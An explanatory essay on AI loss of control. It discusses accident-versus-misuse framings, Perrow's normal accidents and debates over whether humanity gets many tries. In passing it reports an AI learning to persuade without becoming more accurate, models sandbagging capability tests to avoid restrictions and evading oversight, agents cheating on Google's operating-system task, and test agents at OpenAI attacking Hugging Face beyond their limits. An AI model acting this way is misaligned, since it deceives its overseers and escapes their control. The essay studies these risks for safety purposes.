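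Loss of control is not always an accident. Bengio and colleagues say that somebody could also design or instruct an AI to undermine human control, which would be malicious use. They consider misalignment the more common concern, and trace it to misspecified goals and goal misgeneralisation. In one experiment they give as an example, an AI that received human feedback on its answers got better at convincing people it was right without becoming more accurate.

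Bengio and colleagues reserve "loss of control" for very severe cases. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) instead distinguishes three degrees by how severe and lasting the damage is: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. This scale is more useful for cases like the attack on Hugging Face, where agents got well outside their limits but people stopped them.

### Whether the word excuses negligence

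Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objected to using these terms for existential risk ("x-risk"). He thought "accident" makes a disaster sound unpredictable and so absolves the people who built the system, while "misuse" suggests a supervillain. He expected most of the danger to come from people in between. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, he wrote, but many people will accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit.

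Several readers disagreed about the word "accident". Rohin Shah said that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. "Structural" seemed to him more forgiving, because it suggests that nobody in particular was at fault. Steven Byrnes mentioned the official commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, which assigned plenty of blame. He also wanted to keep some word for an AI that kills everyone against its makers' wishes, since newcomers tend to assume that the makers must have wanted it. Rob Bensinger worried that "accident" sounds minor, like breaking a plate. But he thought "recklessness" could be worse, because researchers would check whether they felt reckless, find that they didn't and stop worrying.

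Krueger conceded that Shah had a point, and said his main objection was to treating accident and misuse as the only two options. He also wrote that "a known side-effect is not an accident." He is right under the 2016 definition, which requires the result to be unexpected, but the broader definition covers any harm that no person intended, including known side effects. The Uber engineers did not intend anyone to die, but they could have expected that a car without its emergency brake might hit somebody.

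The original claim can become an excuse of this kind. A builder who believes that a botched AI won't work has no reason to prepare for one that works but pursues the wrong goal, and will be surprised if that happens. But Brown was telling people to prepare for this in 1999, so nobody can convincingly call it unforeseeable now.

### What each outcome asks of safety work

Failures in which an AI doesn't work call for testing and reliability engineering. Suppose a company wants to know whether its AI fails less than once in 1,000 tasks. If the rate were one in 1,000, the AI would have only about a 5% chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of completing 3,000 independent tasks without a failure. So 3,000 successes in a row are good evidence that the rate is lower, provided the test tasks resemble the real ones. Companies can also try a system in a closed environment first and keep a fallback in case it fails. According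 to Bengio and colleagues, such methods reduce failures, but none yet makes AI reliable enough for critical uses.

A test like this can provide very little evidence about an AI's goals. The CoinRun AI could have passed 3,000 levels like those in its training even though it had learned the wrong goal. To check a goal, testers have to think of likely substitutes for it, then find situations where those substitutes would lead to different behaviour from the intended goal.

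*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) separates verification, which assesses whether a system works as specified, from specification and validation, which define what the system is for. A navigation app that works as specified but sends traffic past a school would pass verification.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives a further reason why ordinary software methods are not enough. They assume that people explicitly programmed how the system controls its behaviour. An engineer can find the line of code that makes a hand-written program crash, but a trained model has no line that specifies its goal.

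Writing a goal that rules out side effects is also difficult. Amodei and colleagues consider penalising a robot for every change it makes to its surroundings. If the penalty measures how far the room is from its original state, the robot will also try to stop other people from changing anything. Penalising influence instead can overlook large effects. On one standard mathematical measure, a button that cuts the power to a million homes gives the robot only one bit of influence, because the robot can either press it or not.

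Because nobody can be sure that an AI's goal is right, its developers should look for mistakes before they give it much power. Bengio and colleagues list three features of an AI's position that affect how much damage it could do: how critical the systems around it are, what it can reach, and what it has permission to do. A company can increase these gradually and check the AI's behaviour at each step. If the company finds a wrong goal, it can correct the mistake while the AI can only send emails, for example, and can't yet move money.

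These checks have become harder to carry out. Bengio and colleagues report that leading models now regularly recognise when they are being tested, and that some models scored lower than usual on tests of ability when told that high scores would lead to restrictions. Training models not to evade oversight has helped somewhat, but it can also teach them to evade it in ways that are harder to detect.

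Hostile behaviour calls for security, which assumes that somebody is looking for a way in. An engineer who tests doors for reliability may be happy if 999 out of 1,000 lock properly, but a burglar will look for the one that doesn't. The usual measures are to give the system as few permissions as possible, keep its logs where it can't change them, and pay people to attack the defences before anyone else does.

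The agents in the incidents of 2026 were not hostile, but only defences against an attacker would have stopped them. Knowing that such agents are not hostile does very little to help a company defend itself against them. It matters more to the agents' developers, who can remove the incentive to attack by fixing a test or a reward.

### Broken systems that others depend on

Ordinary reliability problems can still be catastrophic, depending on what the unreliable system is connected to. The best-known account of how small faults lead to catastrophe is *Normal Accidents* (1984), by the sociologist Charles Perrow. He thought two properties make a system prone to disaster. Its parts interact in ways that nobody planned or can easily see, and they are *tightly coupled*, so a fault in one spreads to the next before anyone can step in.

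A university has many complicated interactions, but a problem in one department seldom spreads quickly to the others. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear power plant is both complicated and tightly coupled. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a valve stuck open while a light in the control room suggested that it had closed. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Perrow called such accidents normal because he expected them to happen occasionally even with competent staff. He also warned that extra safety devices may add interactions that nobody understands.

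Other researchers have replied that some complex, tightly coupled operations, such as those on aircraft carriers, have very good safety records. Perrow's theory is therefore more useful for identifying which systems to worry about than for predicting how often disasters will happen.

The argument doesn't require any component to have a goal, so it applies to an AI that is simply erratic. Arnold and Toner (2021) warn in *AI Accidents* that machine learning can fail unpredictably and cripple the systems around it, and that the harm will grow as it becomes part of power plants, hospitals and financial markets.

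Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have their own scheduling program, and each program fails on one day in 1,000. On an average day one program fails, and neighbouring hospitals can help. If the failures are independent, ten or more programs will fail on the same day roughly once in 25,000 years. Now suppose that all the hospitals use the same AI, which also fails on one day in 1,000. The average is still one affected hospital a day, but about once every three years all 1,000 are affected together and cannot help each other.

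Turchin and Denkenberger consider the extreme case, in which an AI that runs the whole world halts because of a bug. Everything it controls could stop with it, including critical infrastructure and people's brain implants, or its robots could carry on without supervision. They think a halt at this late stage is unlikely, but note that a halt becomes more dangerous as the AI grows more advanced.

An AI that breaks down after a country has come to rely on it does harm, whatever its goal was. The old claim treats "it just stops working" as the safe outcome, which was reasonable for an experimental program on one researcher's computer because nobody depended on it. Perrow's theory suggests making AI systems that a country relies on less tightly coupled, for instance by keeping manual alternatives, using several suppliers and adding delays that give people time to intervene. Delays and manual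 alternatives would also limit what an AI with the wrong goal could do.

### How many tries people get

People can tolerate frequent accidents of most kinds because they learn from each one. People disagree about whether this approach will also work for accidents in which a very capable AI has the wrong goals.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are the best-known pessimists. The claim in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is slightly narrower than the title. It is about a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques", as quoted by Ethics Unwrapped. Developers now train an AI until it performs well, without fully understanding what they have produced. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such an AI to end up with goals that nobody chose.

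Proponents of the argument can accept that goal errors show early and that people get many attempts to correct them in weak AIs. But they argue that the corrections must still work on the first attempt at an AI strong enough to defeat everyone, because people can't test them there without risking their lives. They compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't retrieve for repairs after launch. Suppose that safety depends on ten corrections, each with a 90% chance of still working in the stronger AI. If these chances are independent, the chance that all ten will work is only about 35%.

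In *More Was Possible*, a critical review of the book, Collier complains that it does not fully explain its premises. One premise that needs a lot of support is a sharp line between AIs that people can contain and the first one that they can't. If AI improves gradually, the first AI past the line may be only slightly stronger than one that people have just managed to stop, so what they learned from that one should mostly still apply. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that gradual improvement doesn't help much if nobody can tell where the line is.

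Goertzel, once head of research at Yudkowsky's institute, has been making the opposite case for more than fifteen years. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*, Goertzel (2010) said that he had never seen a clear argument for the institute's warnings and had to construct one himself. In his version, an advanced AI without a provably Friendly design will probably have a hard takeoff, and will then probably be one of the vast majority of possible minds that don't fit human values well enough to keep people around. He thought the argument made sense if one accepted its premises, but he didn't accept them.

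In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, his response to the 2025 book, he argues mainly that people will build AIs that start with some version of human values and the job of serving at least some humans, rather than pick a mind at random from all possible minds. He accepts that a system could in theory be brilliant at understanding the world and narrow-minded about its goals, but sees no reason to think this likely. As evidence that intelligence and values go together, he says that mammals tend to be both more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles, and that training can influence how language models behave.

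Mammals are weak evidence, because they evolved to care for their young and an AI has no such history. Language models are better evidence, but they also show how the argument can fail. They are first trained on human writing, as Goertzel would want, yet fairly small amounts of bad training have still made them behave like the villains in that writing.

Goertzel compares building AI to raising children. If he is right, people should notice mistakes in an AI's values as it grows up among them, and can correct many by changing what it does and learns. He also wants thousands or millions of people to take part in its development, so that no single attempt would decide the outcome. He does not claim that this guarantees safety. He is more worried that fear of AI will push the work into secrecy or into the hands of a small elite, and that mass unemployment will cause chaos before superintelligence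 arrives. *Why Yudkowsky is probably wrong* (Clark, 2025) endorses Goertzel's review.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan reach a fairly calm conclusion without assuming that AIs will have good values. They argue that a new capability affects the economy slowly, because companies first have to build products, change how they work and deal with regulation. Their original 2025 essay applied similar reasoning to wrong goals, arguing that nobody will let an AI make important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. An AI that takes its orders absurdly literally will fail long before that. Goal errors therefore show up early, and people correct them as they correct other defects, with many chances to get the goals right.

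One of their May 2026 posts gives a small example. Google had announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system. The agents had apparently cheated in an earlier run, so Google's staff added measures against cheating and ran the task again. Kapoor, Narayanan and their co-authors also complained that Google had not released the code or the logs. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the agents did the work honestly the second time or just copied existing code.

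Gradual promotion defends well against an AI that can't hide its goal, but less well against one capable of what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn.

Some dangers can also arise before AI is widely adopted. Kapoor and Narayanan say that a malicious attacker can skip the slow process of adoption, so they want society to invest in *resilience*, with defences in many places instead of a single barrier around the technology. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested by OpenAI, and they could break into a company without any company first redesigning its workflow to use them.

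Even if people get many attempts, they need time to learn from each. Turchin and Denkenberger guess that about 100 teams are trying to build a general AI and that all of them will succeed within the same two years. If the successes are evenly spread, a new one will arrive about every seven days. Outside investigators spent almost that long at OpenAI investigating a single incident, the Hugging Face attack.
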